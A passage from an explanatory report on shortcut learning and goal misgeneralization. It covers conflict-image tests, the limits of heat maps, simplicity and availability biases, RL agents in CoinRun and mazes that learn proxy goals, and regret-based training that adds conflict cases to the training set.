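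Shuffling also creates artificial edges between patches. In a control experiment, Burgert and colleagues drew the edges of an 8-by-8 grid of shuffled patches onto unshuffled pictures. The basic ResNet-50 scored 0.54 with the edges alone and 0.07 with the patches shuffled, so the edges explain only part of the drop.

The two designs can disagree about the same network even if both are carried out perfectly. Suppose texture adds 3 points to a category's score, shape adds 2, and the network needs more than 3 points to give a confident answer. In a conflict image, the texture's category scores 3 and the shape's category scores 2, so the network chooses the texture's category. If a filter removes half the texture from an ordinary picture, 3.5 points remain and the answer is still right. If shuffling removes all of the shape, only 3 points remain and the network fails. A researcher using conflict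 images would conclude that the network is biased toward texture, while one who suppressed features would conclude that it depends more on shape.

The dispute is also partly about how to define texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues count a surface covered with many small bottles as a texture, whereas Burgert and colleagues could count the bottles' contours as local shape. The experiments all show that an ordinary ResNet-50 relies on small-scale detail more than people do, and that training can change this.

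Conflict images are the more direct test for choosing between rules that fit the training data. A classifier that has learned both the expression and the word might still label every face correctly once the words are erased, which would suggest that it doesn't need them, yet follow the word whenever the two conflict.

### Heat maps

A *heat map*, or attribution map, marks the parts of an image that contributed most to a classifier's answer. Researchers wouldn't need conflict images if these maps reliably showed which feature the classifier had learned.

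One common method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. It divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, grays out random combinations of them, and records the classifier's output each time. It then fits a simple formula $g$, which adds up a weight for each visible patch, by minimizing

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

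Here $f(z)$ is the classifier's output for the altered picture $z$, $z'$ records which patches are visible, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to altered pictures that are close to the original. LIME also limits how many patches can have a nonzero weight. Suppose a classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.90 for a wolf on snow, 0.85 with only the snow visible, 0.10 with only the animal visible and 0.05 with neither. The fitted weights are 0.80 for the snow and 0.05 for the animal, so the map highlights the snow. Other methods calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel, as Langosco and colleagues did for the CoinRun critic.

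The wolf example comes from an experiment in the same paper. To see whether people would notice a bad classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues trained one on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, including a husky on snow labeled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labeled "husky". Before seeing the LIME maps, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a feature it might be using. Afterward, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

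This is good evidence that a map can help people recognize a visible proxy. However, the students had already seen two conflict images, and the second round gave them another look at the same pictures. The experiment also didn't include a sound classifier, so it couldn't show whether the maps would make people wrongly distrust one. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that maps made of patches can't explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the tint isn't confined to any particular patch.

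Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues ran a more demanding test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added an artificial signal to one category: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a classifier used the signal, they made conflict images by adding it to pictures that the classifier had put in other categories, then counted how many switched to the signal's category. They called a classifier "spurious" if more than 85 percent switched and "normal" if fewer than 10 percent did.

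Adebayo and colleagues then scored the similarity of heat maps, treating 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. When a hand X-ray contained the tag and the classifier used it, heat maps from four methods matched the tag's location with scores of 0.65 to 0.81. But when the classifier did not use the tag, the scores were still 0.46 to 0.61. A map that highlights the tag is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relies on it. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background.

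Pictures without the tag are harder, since a map can't highlight a tag that isn't there. For three of the four methods, maps from spurious and normal classifiers still differed on these pictures, with similarity scores of only 0.32 to 0.42. But a user with one classifier has no normal version to compare it with, and wouldn't know which differences matter.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For the spurious classifier, the median was 4 without any explanation and 3 with heat maps, whether or not participants had been warned about possible spurious signals. The median fell to 2 only when participants had both a warning and explanations from a method called TCAV. TCAV measures how much a classifier depends on a concept that the user specifies, so it can expose a spurious signal only if the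 user names the right concept.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may detect unknown spurious correlations. The two views are partly compatible, because an explanation can contain information about a proxy without people noticing it. Heat maps seem most useful for suggesting a feature to test, and conflict images can then show whether the classifier follows it.

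### Features nobody thought to vary

These tests can separate only the features their designers thought to vary. Waterbirds has a group for each combination of bird and background, but a classifier could do well in all four groups and still rely on something else, such as a photographer's watermark.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found a real case of this in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have Chinese writing across the center, but none of the carton pictures in the validation set do. When they put a similar watermark on every validation picture, a ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1 to 49.4 percent, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The average probability it gave to "carton" rose by only 7.56 points, so much of the overall drop probably came from the watermark disturbing the picture in other ways. The gain on cartons is better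 evidence than the overall drop that the network had learned the proxy. Versions of CLIP trained on hundreds of millions or billions of pictures also gained 12 to 16 points on cartons.

A classifier can also use several proxies at once, and training it not to use one may increase its reliance on another. Li and colleagues call this the Whac-A-Mole problem. They built a dataset called UrbanCars, where the task is to distinguish city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car 95 percent of the time.

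They then used a method called gDRO, which gives more weight in training to groups where the classifier does badly. It needs labels for the features that define the groups. Subtracting the gaps that Li and colleagues report from overall accuracy gives these results, in percent:

| Labels available in training | Only background unusual | Only object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither (ordinary training) | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
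| object | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| background | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| both | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |

With labels only for the object, the classifier became much better at handling unusual objects and much worse at handling unusual backgrounds. Accuracy on the hardest pictures still improved, so someone who looked only at that worst group would miss the decline on unusual backgrounds.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains this pattern with a simple linear model. Each feature has a strength $s$, and the classifier is right if the total strength of the features pointing to the correct label exceeds the total strength of those pointing away from it:

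$$M = s_{\text{intended}} + \sum_{\text{agree}} s_j - \sum_{\text{conflict}} s_j > 0$$

Suppose the car has a strength of 1, the background 2 and the object 1.5. On a picture with an unusual background and a usual object, $M = 1 + 1.5 - 2 = 0.5$, so the answer is right. If training removes the classifier's reliance on the object, $M$ falls to −1 and the answer becomes wrong, because the car alone is weaker than the background. When both the background and the object are unusual, the same change raises $M$ from −2.5 to −1, but the answer is still wrong. Alavi proves that in this model, removing a proxy never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy in other groups.

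The evidence for the same effect is weaker on ImageNet. Li and colleagues found that training the last layer of a ResNet-50 on pictures with altered textures increased the watermark's benefit for cartons from 30 to 36 points. But ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per category, so the increase is only three pictures. They reduced reliance on watermark, texture and background together by training a separate output layer for each, but someone must list the proxies in advance to use this method.

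The same limit applies to claims that a classifier no longer relies on a proxy. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that the usual evaluations mainly confirm that a model avoids specific known proxies, not that it uses meaningful features. Alavi gives a statistical bound on a classifier's error under a set of tested edits, such as replacing the background, but the bound doesn't cover proxies that those edits don't test.

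Another approach starts from a model's mistakes instead of a list of suspected features. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) applies this to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The researchers collected errors that GPT-4o made on existing benchmarks, then used human and model annotators and synthetic variations of the pictures to identify which errors were caused by spurious correlations. The resulting benchmark covers 124 types of correlation, with one realistic and ten synthetic questions for each. The best of 15 models answered 37.1 percent correctly. Because the researchers selected the questions from another model's failures, this score doesn't show how often such errors occur in ordinary use. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples raised accuracy to 78.4 percent, and the improvement apparently extended to correlations that the models hadn't seen in fine-tuning.

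Alavi automates a similar search. A vision-language model describes the pictures that a classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, and those it confidently gets right. A language model turns the differences into hypotheses, such as an unusual background. The procedure then edits the pictures to test each hypothesis, and compares the change in the classifier's output with the effect of an irrelevant edit of the same kind. This can find features that the designers hadn't considered, but it needs informative mistakes or uncertain answers to examine. When the correlation is complete, a classifier that follows the proxy may confidently get every available picture right.

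## Why training favors one fitting rule over another

A trained network gives a definite answer to every conflict case, although its training data allow more than one. The answer depends on the network's architecture, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts its weights), the random starting weights, and any earlier training on other data. These give training an *inductive bias*, a tendency toward some rules over others that fit equally well. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization depends mostly on this bias, because almost every real task needs varied training and has proxies. They expect an agent to learn a proxy that is easier to learn than the intended goal, either because it uses simpler features or because the agent encounters it more often.

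### Learning the easier feature first

*Gradient descent*, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that most reduces the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. For a classifier with two labels, coded as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a common loss is

$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right), \qquad m = y\,f(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's output and $m$ is the margin, which is positive when the answer is right and grows as the network becomes more confident in that answer. The influence of one example on the output is proportional to $1/(1+e^{m})$, which is 0.5 when the margin is 0 and about 0.007 when it is 5. An example that the network already classifies correctly and confidently therefore has almost no further effect on the weights.

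Suppose a classifier for the photographs of faces computes $f = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, where $x_1 = \pm 3$ represents the word and $x_2 = \pm 1$ represents the expression. The two always agree in training. If both weights start at zero, every update changes $w_1$ three times as much as $w_2$, so the word always contributes nine times as much to the output as the expression. When the margin reaches 5, the word contributes 4.5 and the expression 0.5. For a smiling face marked SAD, the output is 0.5 − 4.5 = −4, so the classifier gives "sad" a probability of 98 percent. Without the words, $w_2$ would have kept growing until the expression contributed the whole margin.

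*Gradient Starvation* (2020) studies this effect in neural networks. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which used it to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. The later paper proves that in a simplified network with two features whose learning is coupled, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one.

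It also gives a simple demonstration with points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the two categories, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. A slight shift of the points opened a narrow gap between the categories, and the network then used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimizer and a different architecture did not restore the curved boundary. A penalty on large outputs did, which supports the explanation, because the penalty stops the network from becoming very confident from one feature alone.

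Differences in learning speed also matter. For very wide networks trained on squared error, the error can be split into separate patterns, each of which shrinks at its own rate. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use this standard result, in which the share of pattern $i$ that remains after time $t$ is

$$e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ measures how readily the network picks up that pattern. If one pattern has a $\lambda$ ten times as large as another, 63 percent of the slower pattern's error remains when the faster one is down to 1 percent.

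Lim and colleagues studied data in which most but not all examples follow a proxy. In a linear network, the features shared by the largest groups of examples had the largest $\lambda$, and they still had more influence on the output after training. The analysis also shows that a proxy can dominate even when training includes the penalty on large outputs, so gradient starvation is probably only part of the explanation.

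### Simplicity bias

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the feature that is easiest to learn. This definition would be circular if the only evidence that a feature is easy were that networks learn it. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by defining simplicity in advance, as the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the categories as well as possible. For example, if a feature is a single number, a classifier needs one cutoff when one category lies below zero and the other above, and four when the categories alternate in five bands along the number line.

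They built datasets with one simple feature and many banded ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To see which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples so that it no longer matched the labels. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the banded features, even 249 of them, had no effect. The banded features were not too hard to learn, since networks trained on the same number of examples without the simple feature used them to reach 100 percent accuracy.

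Shah, Tamuly and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one simple feature and one three-band feature. Training increases the weights on the simple feature, while the weights on the three-band feature barely change.

Their best-known test uses images that join a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset to a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Every image in one category has a 0 and an automobile, and every image in the other has a 1 and a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit. Swapping the photographs at random left their outputs essentially unchanged, so they would put a 0 joined to a truck in the automobile category. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeated the test with ten categories and again found that the network relied mainly on the digits.

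One of the four networks, GoogLeNet, reached only 95.4 percent accuracy on the photographs alone, compared with 100 percent on the joined images. The digit was therefore a slightly better feature for that network, which could explain why it relied on digits. That explanation doesn't apply to the banded data. In one experiment, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues even weakened the simple feature so that it could predict only 95 percent of the labels, while every banded feature could predict them all. The networks still used only the simple feature, and their test accuracy stayed around 95 percent.

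A search over the optimizer's learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not improve this result, though the paper cautions that some other change to the optimizer might. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that large learning rates can make networks more robust to proxies, so learning rate seems to matter in at least some tasks.

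This definition of simplicity is harder to apply to CoinRun because nobody has counted the pieces of either rule's boundary in the space of game pictures. "Go right" is plausibly simpler than "get the coin", since pressing right is a good move almost everywhere, while seeking the coin requires finding it in the picture. But people find coins easy to see, and the judgment that "go right" is simpler was made after seeing what the agent did.

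### Availability and predictivity

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, which is how often it gives the right label in training, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract and use it. Two completely correlated features have the same predictivity, so only availability can favor one of them.

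To vary the two properties separately, they generated inputs from two hidden values, a "core" feature that gave the right label 90 percent of the time and a "shortcut" that was no more predictive. They made the shortcut more available by scaling up its contribution to the input. They then measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier would.

When the two features were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. A large enough advantage in availability could outweigh lower predictivity. For example, when a shortcut's contribution was 64 times as large as the other feature's, networks over-relied on it even though it was right only 85 percent of the time. Deeper networks had a stronger bias toward the more available feature.

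Linear models were relatively unbiased in these experiments, although the linear classifier in the face example strongly favored the word. The results differ because neither feature in the experiments always predicts the label. One particular balance between the features therefore gives the lowest loss, and a linear model can reach it whatever each feature's scale. In the face example, the features are completely correlated, so every positive balance fits the labels and nothing corrects the larger feature's advantage.

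Hermann and colleagues also derived a condition for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a standard nonlinear unit. Let $a_i$ be the availability of feature $i$, and let $\mu_i$ be a number that rises with its predictivity. The network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

$$a_1 \mu_1 > a_2 \mu_2$$

Features that are right 85 and 90 percent of the time have $\mu$ values of 1.04 and 1.28. By this formula, the network relies more on the less predictive feature once that feature is about 24 percent more available. The derivation assumes a very wide network and uses several approximations. The difference in sensitivity also appears only in the ninth derivative of the paper's measure, so the formula predicts the direction of the bias better than its size.

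In images, how much space a feature takes up seems to affect its availability. Hermann and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square, each with a color that helped predict the label. The classifier favored the larger shape even when its color was less predictive. They found a similar pattern in the Waterbirds pictures. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on conflict cases fell much further than it would have for the best possible classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background, and removing the background's color each improved accuracy on those cases.

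This suggests that a designer could influence which rule training favors without any labeled conflict cases. To get an emotion detector, for example, the designer could shrink or blur the written words. All four rules in the table of faces would still fit the labels, but the expression would become easier to use relative to the word. However, the designer would have to know that the word is the proxy, and could then erase it instead.

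### A yellow line, a red line and a yellow gem

For agents, the clearest test of a choice between two visual features is a maze experiment. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, placed at random each time. "Go to the yellow object" and "go to the line" both fit every training maze. They then put a red line and a yellow gem in new mazes, and the agent went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. They left out trials in which the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

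Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with the test that weakens the evidence that the agent preferred color to shape. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about 20 percent of the time. An agent with no preference might go to whichever object it can see, and choose at random if it can see both or neither. If the two objects disappear independently, that agent would reach the gem 65 percent of the time. This makes 65 percent a fairer comparison than 50, though the result of 89 percent is still well above it.

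Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler version with a 5-by-5 maze, no dead ends, pure colors and objects that were always visible at the agent's resolution. This cut a training run from about 40 GPU-hours to 40 GPU-minutes, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. In one experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed, and tested each on 1,000 mazes. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20 percent of the time, so the researchers counted choosing an object 80 percent of the time as a full preference.

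Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, which matched the original result. But when the line was green, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. An agent that valued color over shape should have chosen the gem in both tests.

Their explanation is that a picture reaches the agent as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a combination of red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line through either channel. On a black background, it would detect these objects:

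| Channel the agent uses | Red line and yellow gem | Green line and yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| red | both objects | only the gem |
| green | only the gem | both objects |

An agent that relies on the red channel can't detect a green line, so it goes to the gem. An agent that relies on the green channel can detect both objects, and may choose the line because it looks just like the training goal in that channel. Neither agent has learned "yellow" or "line" as a person understands those words.

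Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this by training another 100 agents on black backgrounds and giving them a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. If the explanation is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Their preference between the lines accounted for 56 percent of the variation in their preference between the gem and the red line, so the channel explains much but not all of the behavior.

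One experiment counts against a purely channel-based explanation. Agents were trained to reach a red line on a black background, so the goal was visible only in the red channel. When these agents then had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the gem. The researchers had expected them to prefer the yellow line, since it looks the same in the red channel as the training line, and couldn't explain the result.

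Much can depend on the random seed, which here also determined the training mazes. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving through the maze competently. If such agents occur once in 512 runs, a researcher who trains ten has about a 2 percent chance of seeing one.

In CoinRun, however, different seeds led to the same kind of behavior. A likely reason for the contrast is that the red and green channels show a yellow line equally well, so small differences early in training can determine which channel the agent uses. When one feature is much easier to learn, as with the joined digits and photographs, every run tends to end up using it.

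### Collecting keys instead of opening chests

A proxy can also be easier to learn because it gives the agent more frequent signs of progress. Langosco and colleagues show this with a maze that contains keys and locked chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and gives the agent a reward. Picking up a key gives no reward by itself.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. With 3 keys and 6 chests, for example, the agent could open only 3 chests, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so with 6 keys and 3 chests, half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen.

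The rule "collect as many keys as possible" does not fit the training rewards perfectly, because an agent that never opened a chest would earn nothing. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned behavior as collecting keys while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest the agent may have learned this behavior because keys are a less sparse goal than opened chests.

The training method, PPO, could explain why the agent collects more keys than it needs. The critic's estimate of future reward can rise as soon as the agent picks up a key, because the agent is then more likely to open a chest soon. PPO then makes the actions that led to the key more probable, even before the agent opens a chest. The training mazes never had spare keys, so the agent had no chance to learn when to stop collecting them. Langosco and colleagues did not examine the critic in this maze, so this explanation is untested.

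### Pretraining and larger models

*Pretraining* is earlier training on other data, usually a much larger and more varied set, and it can supply information that an ambiguous training set lacks. A network that has already seen wolves in forests and huskies on snow has features that separate the animal from its background, so "wolf" may be easier to learn than it would be from scratch. Earlier training can also make the intended rule harder to learn. In Brown and Young's maze experiments, agents kept preferences from their first training goal after the goal had changed.

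The evidence on whether pretrained image models choose the intended feature is mixed. Hermann and colleagues found that models pretrained on ImageNet also rely too heavily on the background in Waterbirds. The largest comparison, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), tested 194 public models that, like CLIP, measure how well a picture matches a piece of text. The models had between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and were not trained further on the test tasks.

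One task was to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair color is correlated with gender. Another was to recognize the type of car in UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object can conflict with the car type. The table shows how closely the models' rankings by size and by amount of training data matched their rankings on each test. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

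| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were better at ordinary recognition but hardly any better on the worst group in UrbanCars. Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size. The larger model did better on UrbanCars in 12 cases and worse in 13, with an average drop of 4.2 points. In one series of three models, worst-group accuracy went from 82.4 to 34.4 to 50.4 percent as size increased. Because individual results varied so widely, the average drop is weak evidence that size does harm, but the comparisons show no reliable benefit either.

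Model size was clearly related to accuracy in pictures where the background and object both matched the car (0.52), but only weakly where both conflicted with it (0.16). The amount of training data was related to accuracy about equally in both cases (0.53 and 0.54). This suggests that larger models make better use of context, which helps only when the context matches the car.

Sarridis and colleagues also argue that carefully selected data help. Models trained on a filtered collection of about 2 billion pictures averaged 78.7 percent on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1 percent for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. The researchers attribute the gap to filtering alone, but the two groups also contain different kinds of models. For another pair of collections in the same study, each with about a billion pictures, models averaged 62.0 percent with and without filtering,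 but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering either.

These models are small by current standards, and the study provides little evidence about much larger systems. The larger vision-language models in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* also often relied on misleading correlations. Fine-tuning reduced this reliance but lowered their overall performance, possibly because the correlations are useful in ordinary pictures.

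Both studies measured which features the models already used. The researchers did not first train the models on labels that fit two rules, so neither study tests quite the same thing as the joined digits and photographs. A model may succeed because its pretraining data contained many examples where the features disagreed, in which case the two rules never both fit the data.

The same problem affects older benchmarks, such as one that shows wolves on snow and huskies elsewhere. A model with enough pictures of wolves and dogs in its pretraining data could classify the conflict cases correctly because they are no longer out-of-distribution. Its success wouldn't show how it would handle two features that had always appeared together in its training. To test that, researchers have to control what the model saw in pretraining, or invent a correlation that could have no counterexamples in its earlier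 data.

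## Adding training cases that separate the rules

The most direct way to teach the intended rule is to add conflict cases to the training set, with the correct rewards or labels. The proxy then no longer fits the data perfectly, so an agent that follows it gets less reward, and a classifier that follows it is less accurate.

### What it costs to follow the proxy

Suppose a share $p$ of CoinRun levels are conflict cases, with the coin somewhere other than the end. An agent that just runs right still hits the coin by accident in a share $q$ of them. Compared with an agent that always gets the coin, it loses this fraction of the reward:

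$$1 - \bigl[(1-p) + pq\bigr] = p(1-q)$$

If $p$ is 2 percent and $q$ is 50 percent, the loss is 1 percent, or an average reward of 9.9 instead of 10. This is a small incentive. Hilton and colleagues' CoinRun agent lost about half as much by failing 1 level in 200.

The invisible-coin test estimates $q$. When Shah and colleagues ran it in their own version of CoinRun, the agent earned nearly the same reward as with a visible coin, so it was probably hitting coins only by accident. Their agent differed from the one Langosco and colleagues trained, so the result doesn't show whether coins slightly attracted the original agent.

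How easily an agent learns the intended goal doesn't depend only on how much reward it loses by following the proxy. If $q$ were zero, it would lose the most reward, but it would never touch a coin in the middle of a level. PPO could make running past the coin less likely, but it would have no successful attempts to reinforce. Accidental hits reduce the lost reward, but they also give the agent its first rewards for touching a coin away from the wall.

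Training gives a classifier the correct label for every picture, whatever the classifier answers. In the earlier example with faces, the classifier had a margin of 5 on ordinary photographs and gave an output of −4 for a smiling face marked SAD. If one photograph in 100 is such a face, labeled "happy", its influence on the weights is 0.98, while the other 99 together have an influence of about 0.66. Training therefore starts to shrink the weight on the word. A large network can instead memorize the few exceptions and keep using the word for new pictures.

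### Moving the coin in some training levels

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Placing it randomly in 2 percent of levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and higher percentages reduced it further. Two percent was the smallest nonzero percentage they tried, so fewer levels might be enough.

The test levels also had randomly placed coins, so these agents had already trained on levels of that kind. The experiment shows that a few conflict cases can change which goal an agent learns, but not that the agent would seek a coin in a part of the level where it had never found one.

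Shah and colleagues tested this by varying the range of coin positions in training. Agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it. They averaged the results over 10 training runs and tested each on 1,000 episodes. They also used a different training method, a network with memory, and about 100 million training levels, so the benefit of varied coin positions doesn't depend on one setup.

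However, the change was larger than "the rightmost 20 percent" suggests. The coin's position varied in steps of 10 percent, so it could be 80, 90 or 100 percent of the way along. If these were equally likely, the coin was short of the end in two thirds of the levels. Even an agent that hit nine out of ten of those coins by accident would lose 6.7 percent of the reward, compared with 1 percent in the earlier calculation.

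Designers can sometimes add conflict cases without planning each one, for example by making training episodes longer. In another game, Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for collecting apples and penalized it when monsters caught it. Shields protected the agent and destroyed monsters on contact. In 25-step episodes, monsters were almost always present, so "prefer shields to apples" worked nearly as well as "prefer shields while there are monsters". Agents trained on these episodes kept collecting shields in 200-step episodes after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had encountered levels without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

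### Why the maze needed more variation

Small changes were less effective in the maze with the cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top-right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents did better in fully random mazes as the region grew, but still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Mini and colleagues trained their agent with a 5-by-5 region, and it still went to the corner in some mazes.

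This is surprising if one counts only conflict cases. If every square in a 5-by-5 region were open and equally likely, the cheese would be in the exact corner in only 4 percent of mazes. A likely explanation is that going toward the corner first barely reduces the reward when the cheese is always nearby. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, a 20-step detour reduces the reward's value by only 2 percent. An agent that goes toward the corner, then to any cheese close by, therefore earns almost the full reward in training but can fail when the cheese is far away. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that runs past the coin loses the whole reward unless it turns back.

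The 2 percent in CoinRun is the share of levels with a randomly placed coin, while the maze experiment varied how far the cheese could be from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues combined the two in a similar maze, putting the cheese exactly in the corner in most training levels and somewhere in a surrounding region in the rest. Ordinary training gave poor results for every region size, even when the region was the whole maze. Apparently, a wide range of positions is not enough if the conflict cases are too rare.

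In the same study, ordinary training needed about 10 percent conflict cases in this maze and in a version of the game with keys and chests. It needed only about 1 percent in a third game, where the mouse had to reach cheese that was usually on a dish.

The dish experiment also shows that the threshold depends on how the agent receives its information. The cheese and the dish played symmetrical roles, except that the agent's input had six identical channels for the dish and only one for the cheese. When each had one channel, ordinary training was fairly robust even if conflict cases were very rare. With more channels for the dish, ordinary training was much more likely to produce agents that went for the dish. The rewards were the same in each version, so this is good evidence that a more available proxy takes more conflict cases to overcome.

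Longer training can partly compensate for having few conflict cases. When the cheese and dish were apart in 0.1 percent of levels, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. The study also tested alternative methods that choose training levels according to how badly the agent does in them. At lower percentages, most of these methods did better after 200 million steps than ordinary training did after 1.5 billion.

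### Choosing levels by regret

An agent's *regret* in a level is the difference between the best possible expected reward and what the agent's policy is expected to earn. For a policy $\pi$, a level $\theta$ and the true reward $R$, Abdel Sadek and colleagues define it as

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

where $V^R$ is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there. If the cheese is elsewhere and the mouse never reaches it, its regret is close to 1, the value of the cheese. With conflict cases in 1 percent of levels, its average regret is only about 0.01, but a procedure that picks the level with the most regret would pick a conflict case every time.

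*Minimax regret* means choosing the policy whose highest regret is as small as possible. In training, one part of the system (the *adversary*) searches for levels where the agent has high regret, and the agent trains on them. As the agent improves on those levels, its regret there falls and the adversary moves on to others. The adversary doesn't need a description of the proxy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a result for each way of training. They scale rewards so that the total lies between 0 and 1, and assume that training finds a policy within some small distance $\varepsilon$ of the best score. Let $\alpha$ be the share of conflict cases in training and $\beta$ their share after deployment. In each conflict case, some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true reward by more than $C$. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy that ordinary training would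 accept, that is optimal for the proxy after deployment, and for which

$$V^R(\pi;\text{deployment}) < \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\text{deployment}) - \beta C$$

The proof uses a policy that follows the proxy everywhere. It loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in each conflict case, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. This is the earlier calculation with $q$ set to zero. The theorem shows only that such a policy is good enough to be accepted. Whether training finds it depends on inductive bias.

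With minimax regret, every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best score satisfies

$$G^R(\pi;\text{deployment}) \le \varepsilon$$

If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of levels. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, $C$ is 0.9, and conflict cases make up 1 percent of training levels but 100 percent of levels after deployment. Ordinary training could accept a policy whose average regret after deployment is more than 0.9, while minimax regret training would allow at most 0.02.

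The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen. It is also weaker when the agent can't see the whole level. Two levels may then look the same but require different actions, so no policy can avoid regret in both. This applies to CoinRun when the coin is still off the screen.

An adversary that looks for difficult levels by searching for low reward often picks levels that nobody could solve. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, the cheese was unreachable in about 80 percent of the adversary's stored maze levels for most training mixtures, compared with about 18 percent of ordinary levels. The resulting agents did badly even when the cheese was in the corner. Regret avoids this problem because it is zero in an unsolvable level.

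### How well regret-based training works

No practical method finds the exact minimax policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two approximations, PLR and ACCEL. PLR samples new levels, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores those with the highest estimates for the agent to train on. ACCEL also makes small changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. In the main experiments, these edits could produce variations of a conflict case but could not turn an ordinary level into one.

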